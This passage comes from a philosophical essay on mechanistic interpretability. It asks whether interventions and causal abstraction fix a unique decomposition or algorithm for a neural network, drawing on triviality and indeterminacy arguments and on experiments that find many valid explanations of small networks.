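These are not trivial variants. Both $B_1$ and $B_2$ affect the output, whereas $D_1$ never does. But every intervention on the circuit has a counterpart in the recoded model. To imitate setting $B_1$ to 1, one holds $D_1$ at 1 and changes the rule for $D_2$ to $\mathrm{XNOR}(A_3, A_4)$. To imitate setting $B_1$ to 0, one holds $D_1$ at 0 and makes $D_2$ equal 1 when $A_3$ and $A_4$ differ. (Geiger, Harding and Icard attach the first recipe to the value 0, which is a slip.)

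These recipes look contrived because they rewrite a rule instead of just fixing a value. They still behave like ordinary interventions in two respects that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues single out. The order of interventions on two different variables doesn't affect the result, and a second intervention on the same variable overrides the first.

If we start from the recoded model instead, setting $D_1$ alone is a simple change that doesn't affect the output. To imitate it in the three-gate circuit, we have to set $B_1$ and rewrite the rule for $B_2$ so that the two changes cancel. If recipes of this kind count as interventions, both models predict the result of every intervention, so premise 3 is false.

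### Natural variables and admissible interventions

Philosophers have found the same difficulty outside computing. In 2007 Peter Spirtes showed that two different sets of variables can describe one causal system equally well, and *Green and grue causal variables* extends his result to a large class of linear models. The title refers to a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. Roughly, something is "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. The definition looks artificial because it mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

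A monist can answer that a neural network comes with its own variables. Suppose a network has one neuron for $D_1$ and another for $D_2$. Changing $D_1$ only requires editing one activation, while changing $B_1$ requires rewiring the inputs to $D_2$. On this view, the network contains $D_1$ and $D_2$, and the three-gate circuit is just a clever way of describing them. I think this is right about that network, and the argument doesn't assume its conclusion, because the list of neurons in the network's file is the same whoever reads it. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge the intuition that such a system doesn't really implement the circuit.

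But a rule that admits only neurons would also rule out the claim that the trained network implements the circuit, because the match there needed a rotation. A compromise is to admit only linear recodings, such as rotations. This would exclude the recoding above, since no weighted sum of $D_1$ and $D_2$ equals their XNOR. It also has some basis in how networks work, because each layer begins by taking weighted sums. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that has a non-linear representation. But they also cite small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) that store symbols in a plainly non-linear way, with a vector's direction encoding the symbol and its size encoding the position. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues decline to build linearity into the theory for this reason. The monist can't remove the restriction altogether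 either, because any network would then map to any algorithm, by a theorem that holds under mild conditions.

Perhaps the monist could count the two models as the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The circuit and the recoded model pass this test if recodings are admissible. But then there is no fact about whether the network has an intermediate part that does nothing, and a decomposition was supposed to answer such questions. Sun and Toneva themselves treat a network's alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for implementing it.

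Some variables are bad choices for reasons that have little to do with taste. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* gives the example of total cholesterol and heart disease. Studies that use total cholesterol find inconsistent effects, because one can raise the total by raising LDL, which is harmful, or HDL, which is protective. Setting total cholesterol to a given level is therefore an ambiguous intervention. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* makes precise a related requirement that an intervention is well-defined only if the effect of interest is well-defined too. Woodward's *The problem of variable choice* (2016) assumes that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis, and defends several criteria of this general kind.

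A monist can accept all of this, and it rules out many bad decompositions. But it doesn't distinguish between the two models here, because setting $D_1$ to 0 is no more ambiguous than setting $B_1$ to 0, given the rest of the model.

The phrase "once the rest of the model is in place" hides a circularity. Suppose a researcher switches $D_1$ from 1 to 0 in the earlier network with neurons for $D_1$ and $D_2$, and the output stays the same. This seems to refute the three-gate circuit, which predicts that the output will change when $B_1$ does. A defender of the circuit can reply that the researcher also changed $B_2$, since $B_2$ is $\mathrm{XNOR}(D_1, D_2)$, and so did not intervene on $B_1$ alone. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) proves that a natural way of interpreting actions as interventions is circular in this way. If an action counts as an intervention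 on a variable only when its other effects are the ones the model allows, no action can refute the model. The monist has to say which actions change a single part before using those actions to find the parts.

An assumption about the network's structure can secure uniqueness. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) considers systems in which many low-level variables carry out similar functions, as may be the case for genes or neurons. Earlier work had shown that, under a low-rank assumption that captures this structure, the causal graph that best explains the observations is likely to be unique. The paper shows that an existing algorithm for learning the graph also identifies a causal abstraction of the system. Whether a network has this structure depends on the network, not the researcher. So a monist can get uniqueness this way for some networks, but only by showing that they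 meet the assumption.

Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer a different restriction, based on prediction. If the aim is only to explain one precisely specified behaviour of one system, they doubt that anyone could ask for more than the causal match, however odd the recoding. Usually, though, an explanation should also help predict how the system will do on new tasks. A child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces might also be able to compare pairs of arrows, and the three-gate circuit predicts success if the arrows set $B_2$ in the usual way. An artificial recoding gives no reason to expect that success. They conclude that the useful algorithms are encoded in a way native to the system, and that what counts as native may differ between kinds of systems and tasks. This is a sensible reason to prefer some decompositions, but it goes beyond the causal argument, which was supposed to need only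 interventions on the network as it is.

### Two inputs that always agree

The choice of interventions matters even without any recoding. One example is a system with inputs $U_1$ and $U_2$, in which $U_3$ copies $U_1$ and the output $U_5$ copies $U_3$. $U_4$ copies $U_2$ but has no effect on anything, so the output depends only on $U_1$.

Suppose a researcher considers only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1). She proposes a chain $Y_1 \to Y_2 \to Y_3$ in which each variable copies the one before, and she maps $Y_1$ to $U_2$, $Y_2$ to $U_3$ and $Y_3$ to $U_5$. On the input (0,0), setting $Y_2$ to 1 gives the chain the values 0, 1, 1, and setting $U_3$ to 1 in the system gives $U_2$, $U_3$ and $U_5$ the same values. Every other intervention on the middle variable matches too. So the chain passes as a causal abstraction, although it represents $U_2$ as the cause of an output that $U_1$ causes. On the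 input (1,0), the chain would predict 0, but the system would output 1.

The monist can reasonably reply that the mistake came from testing too few interventions. Premise 2 requires testing *every* intervention, and a researcher with complete access can set $U_1$ and $U_2$ separately. Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

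One could instead keep the chain and add the condition that $U_1$ equals $U_2$. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds such conditions by dividing the inputs into a region where a proposed interpretation is highly faithful and a region where it fails. In the first region, the chain gives correct predictions but still has the wrong cause.

Taking "every intervention" literally creates the opposite problem, as the three-gate network shows. Suppose $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both set to 1, which no input does. Because they are equal, the alignment map gives $B_1$ the value 1, as though the first pair matched. But $p$ is now 2, and if the second pair matches, $y$ is 0.02 and the network's answer is 0, while the circuit gives 1. The cholesterol problem recurs here because "make the two neurons equal" covers both (0,0) and (1,1), which have different effects.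 A stricter map could fix this case by requiring both neurons to be zero. But setting $h_1$ to 200 and $h_3$ to 1, with the other two at zero, gives $y = 199 - 198 - 0.99 = 0.01$, so the network's answer is 0 although both pairs "differ". If every setting counts, the circuit does not correctly describe a network that people designed to implement it.

A reasonable rule is to allow every possible input, but to set hidden neurons only to values that some input produces. This rule gives the right verdict in both examples, but it depends on what the possible inputs are. The three-gate network passes if its inputs are zeros and ones. If they can be any numbers, then (200,0,1,0) is an input, and the circuit fails even when no one sets a hidden neuron. This is less of a problem for a language model, because its vocabulary fixes the possible inputs. In practice, though, nobody can try them all, and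 two properties of a text may occur together in every example that a researcher collects.

### Mechanisms, phenomena and parts

In the "new mechanist" account from the philosophy of biology, which Carl Craver helped to develop, explaining something means describing the organised parts that are responsible for it. Craver's test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism is *mutual manipulability*, which requires that changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole and that changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part. The neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ pass because altering them can change the network's answer, and giving the network a different task input alters them.

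Almost any other group of neurons would pass the same tests. Suppose we group $h_1$ with $h_3$, and $h_2$ with $h_4$. The first group is active when the first member of a pair is larger, and the second when the second member is larger. Both groups are mutually manipulable with the network's behaviour, and they satisfy the condition for causal abstraction as long as each group keeps the values of both its neurons. They cut across the groups for $B_1$ and $B_2$, as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 do.

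The monist can reply that both groupings combine the same four neurons, which are the real parts. That works for this network because its neurons were a sensible choice of smallest part, but in a trained network someone would first have to find the smallest parts. The monist can also point out that $B_1$ and $B_2$ take two values each and need an output rule with four cases, while the new groups take four values each and need a rule with sixteen. I find this a persuasive reason to prefer the three-gate circuit, but it appeals to the length of the description, and both descriptions correctly predict the results of the interventions.

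Craver and other mechanists also hold that a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* some phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) traces the point to Stuart Kauffman and concludes that different phenomena generally correspond to different decompositions. If so, the question of what a network's parts are is incomplete unless it specifies which behaviour the parts are meant to explain.

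The monist can respond by specifying the phenomenon. One option is to claim that each behaviour has one correct decomposition. This is weaker than the original thesis, but it still implies that researchers who decompose the same behaviour differently can't both be right. Another option is to choose the network's entire input-output function as the phenomenon. In the three-gate network, the two options give compatible decompositions. For inputs whose second pair matches, $h_3$ and $h_4$ stay at zero, so the mechanism is just the part that handles the first pair, which is already in the full decomposition. This compatibility isn't guaranteed in general. Two behaviours of a language model could require dividing it into parts that only partly overlap, and nobody has a decomposition of everything such a model does to check them against.

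Franklin-Hall's *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* makes the most direct attack on the search for correct parts. Her example is a nerve cell that releases neurotransmitters when exposed to them. The textbook explanation involves receptors, ion channels and membranes. She describes an alternative that divides the cell into four large chunks along its length. Exposure changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last one releases neurotransmitters. This account is true and gets the causal order right, but nobody would accept it as a good explanation.

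Franklin-Hall argues that the mechanists' standards don't exclude dividing neurons into quarters. Craver requires that scientists can detect a part with several independent devices, that they can manipulate it to affect something else, and that it exists in healthy cells. Franklin-Hall argues that quarter-neurons meet all three requirements. Craver also requires that a part has a stable cluster of properties. Quarter-neurons qualify if any degree of stability is enough, but if only the greatest stability is enough, the best parts are those of fundamental physics, and ion channels fail. Franklin-Hall also considers an intermediate version, in which a part's relevant properties must be at least as stable as the behaviour to be explained, and replies that many oddly chosen chunks meet this too.

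Franklin-Hall's *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2016) raises a similar objection to explanation by interventions. She argues that without effective limits on the choice of variables, the approach either gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or leads to explanations that are much too abstract. Networks fit her description well, since the full list of activations satisfies the condition for causal abstraction, and so does a model that connects the inputs directly to the output.

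A monist can again appeal to a single correct hierarchy, since quarter-neurons contain ion channels and layers contain neurons. But a hierarchy doesn't cover groupings that partly overlap, and it doesn't determine which level contains the parts researchers want.

*Good Parts and the Explanatory Mosaic of Science* (2022) answers the charge about carving by arguing that parts are good because of their robust explanatory relations across science. Ion channels presumably qualify because they also help explain heartbeats and muscle contractions, while quarter-neurons explain very little else. A similar principle might work for networks if the same components turned up in many tasks and models. The correct decomposition of one network would then depend partly on what researchers found in others, but the causal argument was meant to settle it by interventions on that network alone.

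## Whether causal structure settles which computation a network performs

The causal argument for monism assumes that a network runs a definite algorithm, which interventions can reveal. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether physical systems run definite algorithms. The triviality objection is that almost any system runs almost any algorithm if we can map its physical states to the algorithm's states however we like. The indeterminacy objection is that some systems perform two different computations even when the mapping is simple and sensible. Banning contrived alignment maps would answer the first objection but not the second, so a monist needs an answer to each.

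### Rocks, clocks and automata

A finite-state automaton is a simple model of a computer, made up of a list of states and rules about which state follows which. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system runs every such automaton. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 as the example.

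The rock's complete physical state never repeats, because gravity and radiation from outside keep changing it slightly. Let $s_1$ be the set of states it passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ the set for the second minute, and so on up to $s_7$. We can map an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, onto the rock by matching A to "$s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" and B to "$s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$". Over the seven minutes the rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any other automaton that takes no input. John Searle made a similar claim in 1992 when, as Shagrir recounts, he argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

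Putnam and Searle were attacking the idea that having a mind consists of running the right program. Their conclusion would also undermine the first premise of the general argument for monism, that a neural network performs one definite computation, because the network would perform every computation.

Chalmers replies that the recipe covers only what the rock happened to do. A system that runs the automaton must go from A to B whenever it is in a state that matches A, however it got there. If the weather had been slightly different, the rock might have entered a state that the recipe doesn't cover. The automaton may also have rules that aren't used in a particular run, such as "C leads to D", and nothing in the rock corresponds to these.

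Chalmers himself shows that this reply is weaker than it looks. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably steps through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a separate series of clock states, and we can match each series to a different run of the automaton. The rock then reliably follows all the automaton's rules, including those that the actual run doesn't use.

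Automata with inputs are only slightly harder to match. If a system gives the right outputs, has a dial and keeps a record of every input, it implements every automaton with that input-output behaviour. For example, a machine that prints zero whatever number it receives, and has a dial and a record of its inputs, also counts as running a program that tests each number for primality and then prints zero whatever the result. The record puts the machine into a different state for every history of inputs, so each state can be matched to the state the prime-testing program would be in after the same inputs.

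Chalmers therefore requires more structure. In his *combinatorial-state automaton*, a state is a list of values, like the symbols on a Turing machine's tape, and the rules specify how each value depends on the others. Each value must correspond to a distinct region of the physical system. He argues that very few systems have the structure to implement a complex automaton of this kind.

A neural network's state is also a list of separate values, so his standard is easy to apply. Each variable of the algorithm must have its own group of neurons. But researchers usually have to recode a trained network's layer before each variable has its own coordinate, and that coordinate may depend on every neuron. The requirement that variables occupy distinct regions then rules out much less.

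### A theorem that matches any algorithm to any network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved, under five assumptions, that causal structure can rule out almost no candidate computations if any one-to-one recoding of each layer is allowed, however complicated.

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
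- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that leads to it without a tie.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron to itself, in an order that respects the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm.

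Under these assumptions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network for all interventions that use values that occur in some run. The theorem applies to any algorithm that solves the task, so if two algorithms solve it by incompatible methods, the network implements both.

The proof builds the recoding one layer at a time. For each layer, it starts with the activations that arise before anyone intervenes on that layer. Because there are only countably many of these activation vectors and a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, some recoding gives each vector its own value on *every* coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole vector, and with it the input and any interventions on earlier layers. If the coordinate for a variable $V$ is 0.58, a lookup table can return the value the algorithm gives $V$ in the run that 0.58 identifies.

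The next step covers interventions on the layer. Suppose the recoded layer is (0.31, 0.72) on the base input and (0.58, 0.14) on the source input, and the first coordinate belongs to $V$. Copying $V$ from the source run produces (0.58, 0.72), a pair that no ordinary run produces. The recoding doesn't yet assign an activation vector to this pair, so we can choose one. By the third assumption, at least one activation vector leads to the answer that the algorithm predicts, and because the network is a continuous function, so do all the vectors close enough to it. There are uncountably many of these vectors, so there is always one that the recoding hasn't used. Assigning the pair to that vector makes the network give the predicted answer.

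The proof relies on the same idea as Chalmers's machine with a record of its inputs. If a layer keeps all inputs distinct, it is a record of them, and one can look up from it anything an algorithm might compute. The interventions then succeed because whoever built the map used the algorithm to work out the result of each one. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, and point out that the theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

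The three-gate network fails the second assumption because its first layer loses the information that the rival circuit needs to compare $A_1$ with $A_3$. No recoding of the hidden layers could therefore match them to that circuit. This shows that the way a network discards information rules out some algorithms, whatever maps people allow. But language models may discard very little information, which would weaken the monist's case. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely keeps all inputs distinct at every layer, if one ignores rounding.

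### Perfect scores from untrained models

Sutter and colleagues tested whether researchers could learn such maps in practice. They measured *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. In one task, the network completes a text containing two names. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi then gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses the answer using a single intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA.

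They looked for this algorithm in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published versions from many stages of training. They tested models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned the task. The researchers trained invertible neural networks of various sizes as alignment maps. With these non-linear maps, they reached 100% accuracy on untrained models with random weights.

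The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, including the start. With linear maps, accuracy instead roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

An untrained model gives wrong answers when nobody intervenes, so it doesn't meet the fifth assumption, and the algorithm isn't really an abstraction of it. The experiment therefore isn't an instance of the theorem. It still counts against treating a high score as proof that a network contains an algorithm, because part of what the score measured came from the map.

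Another experiment used a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the task from the three-gate example, judging whether two pairs show the same relation. One candidate algorithm checks both pairs and compares the results. Another checks only the first pair as a separate step and does the rest at once. With linear maps, both algorithms matched the network much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, so the intermediate results seemed to be located in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect at all three layers, and the results no longer seemed to be located in particular layers. The most complex maps also scored above 80% on networks with random weights.

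A third candidate algorithm was harder to fit. It copies the first object into an intermediate variable and does everything else in one step, and it scored around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, since the hidden layers do seem to contain the information. Geiger, Harding and Icard comment that the required maps were strikingly difficult to identify in the study, which is fair for this candidate but not for the others.

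### What should limit the maps

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep a permissive definition of implementation. They point out that with even a contrived map, people know exactly how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. They limit the maps by requiring that a good explanation help predict new cases, including the network's behaviour after further training.

Another experiment with the two-name task supports this test. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on another. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names. Geiger, Harding and Icard contrast this with work by Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps to locate variables. Those variables helped predict how a model would handle variations on a task, such as judging whether a price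 lies between two numbers when the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

Whether a map works on new cases doesn't depend on anyone's opinion once the cases are specified, but the investigator has to specify them. They could be new names, new kinds of sentence, another language, or the same sentences after more training, and a map could pass some of these tests and fail others. Requiring maps to generalise also rules out those that memorise, but it may leave more than one. For example, the recoding of the three-gate circuit into a model with an idle part, $D_1$, is a single short formula that holds for all sixteen inputs, so there are no further inputs on which it could fail.

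A limit to linear maps is easier to justify by the network's own structure. Each layer begins with weighted sums, so a linear map can pick out what a neuron in the next layer is able to respond to. Over two or three layers, though, a network can extract information that no single weighted sum provides. The choice between linear and non-linear maps therefore depends on whether the question is what the network can use immediately or what it can use eventually. Both are questions about the network, and its weights don't determine which is the right one to ask.

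Sutter and colleagues are inclined to favour linear maps, because in the Pythia results these followed the model's learning, but they say they cannot support this preference with an argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves. They advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to believe that the relevant features are represented linearly. Another option is to prefer simple maps, which requires a way of measuring simplicity.

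The triviality objection therefore doesn't refute monism. A monist can reasonably exclude a map that stores an answer for every intervention, because such a map is a poor account of how a network works. But causal structure alone doesn't justify excluding it, so the monist needs an additional premise.

### A device that is both AND and OR

Indeterminacy arises with much better-behaved maps. In their short book *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) define it as the situation in which a fixed physical system could be computing several functions and there is no fact about which one it computes. An earlier paper with the same title, by Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), describes a device that Shagrir used to illustrate the problem.

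The device has two inputs and one output, and it distinguishes three voltage ranges: low (1–3 volts), middle (3–5) and high (6–10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle range otherwise. To describe the device in zeros and ones, someone has to decide whether the middle range belongs with the high range or the low one.

| Inputs | Output | Middle grouped with high | Middle grouped with low |
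|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| middle, middle | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| middle, high | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Under the first grouping the device is an OR gate, and under the second it is an AND gate. Neither grouping is contrived, and both hold for every possible input. The groupings also satisfy the extra conditions that Chalmers placed on implementation, as Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022) point out about a similar device in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*. Chalmers accepts that some systems perform more than one computation and doesn't find this alarming, since he aimed to show that they don't perform every computation.

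An ordinary two-range gate can also seem indeterminate. Suppose its output is high only when both inputs are high. It is an AND gate if high means "true", but if low means "true" it is an OR gate. Fresco and colleagues show how common this is. A function escapes only if swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves it unchanged, as happens with negation. The proportion of functions with $n$ inputs that escape is

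$$\frac{2^{2^{n-1}}}{2^{2^n}},$$

which is a quarter for two inputs and about one in 65,000 for five.

These swaps don't threaten monism, because they only change labels and so produce trivial variants. Papayannopoulos and colleagues distinguish this *interpretative* indeterminacy from *functional* indeterminacy, which comes from different groupings of the physical states. In their three-range device, the output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and in the middle range otherwise. If we group the middle range with the low range, the device computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. If we group it with the high range, the device computes OR. Swapping "true" and "false" never turns XOR into OR, so the two descriptions differ in more than their labels.

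The philosopher Joe Dewhurst replied in 2018 that such a device has one structure, to which people attach different labels. In his view, the device computes the mapping between its voltage ranges. He grants that it is neither an AND gate nor an OR gate until someone says what the voltages represent, but he denies that these logical descriptions are part of the computation.

Fresco and colleagues object that on Dewhurst's view, an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would compute different functions, as would two electrical gates that work at different voltages. By the same standard, a network would perform a new computation if someone doubled an activation and halved the weights that multiply it, although a monist would call the change trivial. Dimitri Coelho Mollo's version of the reply avoids this problem by keeping only the three types of state and the table of how they combine, regardless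 of voltage.

### Between labelled inputs and outputs

Neural networks have an advantage over these devices because people fix what a network's inputs and outputs mean. In a language model, each input number stands for a particular piece of text, and each output is a score for a possible next piece, so it is already settled whether a high score means "true" or "false". This doesn't settle what role the numbers in between play.

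A small network for XOR makes a useful test case. It takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, which are each 0 or 1, and computes

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad v = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad y = u - 2v.$$

The answer is "yes" if $y$ is positive. If neither input is 1, then $u$, $v$ and $y$ are all 0. If one input is 1, then $u = 1$, $v = 0$ and $y = 1$. If both are 1, then $u = 2$, $v = 1$ and $y = 0$.

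The neuron $u$ has three possible values, like Shagrir's device. It represents OR if 1 is grouped with 2, and AND if 1 is grouped with 0. But here an intervention can decide between these readings. With $v$ held at 0, changing $u$ from 0 to 1 changes the answer from "no" to "yes", while changing $u$ from 1 to 2 leaves the answer the same. The rest of the network therefore responds to 1 as it does to 2, and not as it does to 0, so OR is the right reading. Across all six combinations of values, the answer is "yes" exactly when $u$ is at least 1 and $v$ is 0, which amounts to "OR and not AND".

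*Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* discusses a device that controls an arm in two scenarios. In one, the arm moves if either of two sensors is active, and in the other it moves only if both are. The device has the same causal organisation in both scenarios, so the difference in movement must depend on something outside it. But the relevant surroundings of a neuron are other parts of the same network, so a monist can appeal to them without relying on anyone's interpretation.

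Now suppose the network has a second output, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(u-1)$, which is positive only when $u$ is 2. The first output depends on the difference between 0 and 1, and the second on the difference between 1 and 2. We can describe $u$ as counting the active inputs, whereas calling it an OR neuron or an AND neuron would be arbitrary. Both two-valued readings are coarser versions of this count, so they fit into a single hierarchy. Coelho Mollo's version of the reply seems right here, and the example gives pluralism very little support.

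The same is true when addition and multiplication seem to be rival descriptions. Papayannopoulos and colleagues note that an adding device also multiplies if each number $x$ stands for $2^x$, so that 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 × 4 = 8. In a language model, adding 1 to a word's score multiplies its odds against any other word by about 2.7. One researcher may say that a component adds to the score, and another that it multiplies the odds. Removing the component has the same effect under both descriptions, so they are trivial variants.

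Grouping values by their later effects is less helpful in a large model, because almost any change to an activation alters the output probabilities at least a little. If every alteration matters, hardly any two values belong together, and the correct description is the full arithmetic, or trace, that researchers were trying to simplify. If only the most probable next word matters, many values belong together and the description is simpler. The output labels show which word each score belongs to, but not how large a difference in scores must be to matter.

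Fresco and colleagues recommend examining a component's neighbours as well as the component itself. They discuss a neuron that helps locusts detect approaching objects. Part of this neuron adds its inputs, which amounts to multiplication if the inputs are logarithms. To find out whether they are, scientists have to examine the surrounding structures. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir add that scientists can single out one computational description with the same methods they use to confirm physical hypotheses. But having good reasons to choose one description doesn't make the others false, and monism requires them to be false.

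### Computation without an observer

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) argue that a system's computational organisation doesn't depend on an observer. They are interested in consciousness, which could hardly depend on how someone else chooses to describe a brain or a computer, but most of their argument applies to computation generally.

Those who argue that causal structure settles the computation concede that labels are arbitrary. One person can read a record of changing voltages as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and another can read it as stock prices. But whether a voltage switches a gate doesn't depend on whether anyone calls it "1". Ma and Kanai illustrate this by comparing a Hopfield network, which settles into one of several stored patterns, with a lookup table that gives the same outputs. After a small disturbance the network returns to its pattern, and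 a larger disturbance sends it to another one. Disturbing the table's internal states produces nothing comparable, so the two systems are organised differently, whatever labels people use.

Before anyone can investigate a system's causal organisation, they have to decide where the system's boundary lies, which variables describe its states, and which interventions to consider. Ma and Kanai argue that these decisions are not arbitrary in the way that labels are, because they can be empirically wrong. A bad set of variables leads to predictions of effects that interventions fail to produce. Once the variables and interventions are chosen, the system's behaviour can determine how finely to divide its states. One proposal is to choose the level of detail at which setting the present state gives the most information about the next one.

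This is a convincing answer to the claim that computation is only a matter of interpretation. It helps the monist less, because Ma and Kanai say they have no principle by which the system itself selects the variables, and they accept that different criteria for the level of detail can give different results. In a neural network, one could take single neurons from the file as the variables. That choice doesn't depend on the observer, but it brings back the problem of neurons with many unrelated uses. Anyone who chooses other variables is already taking a view on what the network's parts are.

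Ma and Kanai mention another way to organise a system's states without labels, by grouping states that lead to the same possible future behaviour. In the first hidden layer of the three-gate network, this rule produces two groups. The final answer is 1 when both pairs match and when both differ, so those states form one group. The states in which only one pair matches form the other. The groups therefore distinguish the final answers but not the intermediate results $B_1$ and $B_2$. To recover those results, one has to ask what would happen if the neurons for one pair changed while the neurons for the other stayed the same, and one can ask that only after dividing the layer into those two sets of neurons.

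## Experiments in which several explanations fit the same network

If a network is small enough, researchers can list every candidate explanation of it and count how many pass their tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for networks trained on Boolean functions, which take zeros and ones and return a zero or a one. Their main example computes XOR (1 when exactly one input is 1) and has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

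### Counting every explanation

Researchers usually either find a circuit and then ask what its neurons compute, or start from an algorithm and look for a part of the network that matches it. Each approach has two steps, and each step could have more than one answer, so Méloux and colleagues tested four kinds of uniqueness.

- **Circuits.** They deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and ran what was left as a network of its own. In 85 cases it still computed XOR perfectly.
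- **Readings of one circuit.** For each circuit, they looked for ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron that agreed with the neurons' activations. A circuit had about 536 such readings on average, not counting those that merely swap 0 and 1.
- **Algorithms.** They tested two algorithms for XOR with interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run into another. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly.
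- **Locations.** Each algorithm matched in several places. The two had 159 perfect alignment maps between them.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignment maps rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment map. These figures exclude networks in which no valid explanation was found. They also undercount the circuit readings, because the search covered only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network.

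Training a network on several Boolean functions at once reduced the number of explanations, although the effect levelled off after four functions. This suggests that spare capacity accounts for some of the explanations. Several explanations also fit a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

Many of these explanations disagree less than one would expect from the totals. A circuit and the same circuit with one superfluous connection count as two. Better tests would also remove some readings of a single circuit, as a list of all 24 readings of one circuit in another XOR network shows. One neuron in that circuit is most active when both inputs are 0, least active when both are 1, and in between for mixed inputs. Half of the readings group the mixed inputs with (0,0), which makes the neuron a NAND gate (1 unless both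 inputs are 1). The other half group them with (1,1), which makes it a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0). The mixed inputs have to be grouped one way or the other because Méloux and colleagues allow each neuron only two values.

Other readings differ only in what they predict for states that no input produces. In one, the output neuron negates a neuron in the second layer and ignores its neighbour, while in another it uses both. Their predicted outputs differ only when both second-layer neurons are 0. An interchange intervention can produce this state by taking each neuron's value from a different run, and at most one of the two readings will predict the result correctly. A monist can therefore argue that 536 readings per circuit reflect a weak test. That objection doesn't apply to the alignment maps, which had already passed interchange interventions.

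### Two exact readings of three neurons

A blog post about the study, *Paper Spotlight*, gives a cleaner example. Its network has one hidden layer of three neurons and computes

$$h_1 = \sigma(x_1 - \tfrac12), \quad h_2 = \sigma(x_2 - \tfrac12), \quad h_3 = \sigma(x_1 + x_2 - \tfrac32), \quad y = \sigma(h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3 - \tfrac12).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a very steep curve that turns negative numbers into almost exactly 0 and positive numbers into almost exactly 1. So $h_1$ and $h_2$ copy the inputs, and $h_3$ is 1 only if both inputs are 1.

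In the post, two students called Alice and Bob interpret this network. Alice defines the signals $a_1 = h_1 - h_3$, which means "$x_1$ but not $x_2$", and $a_2 = h_2 - h_3$, which means "$x_2$ but not $x_1$". The output neuron computes OR on them, because $y = \sigma(a_1 + a_2 - \tfrac12)$. Bob defines $b_1 = 1 - h_3$, which means "not both", and $b_2 = h_1 + h_2 - h_3$, which means "at least one". The output neuron computes AND on them, because $y = \sigma(b_1 + b_2 - \tfrac32)$. Substituting the definitions into either formula gives the network's original formula for $y$.

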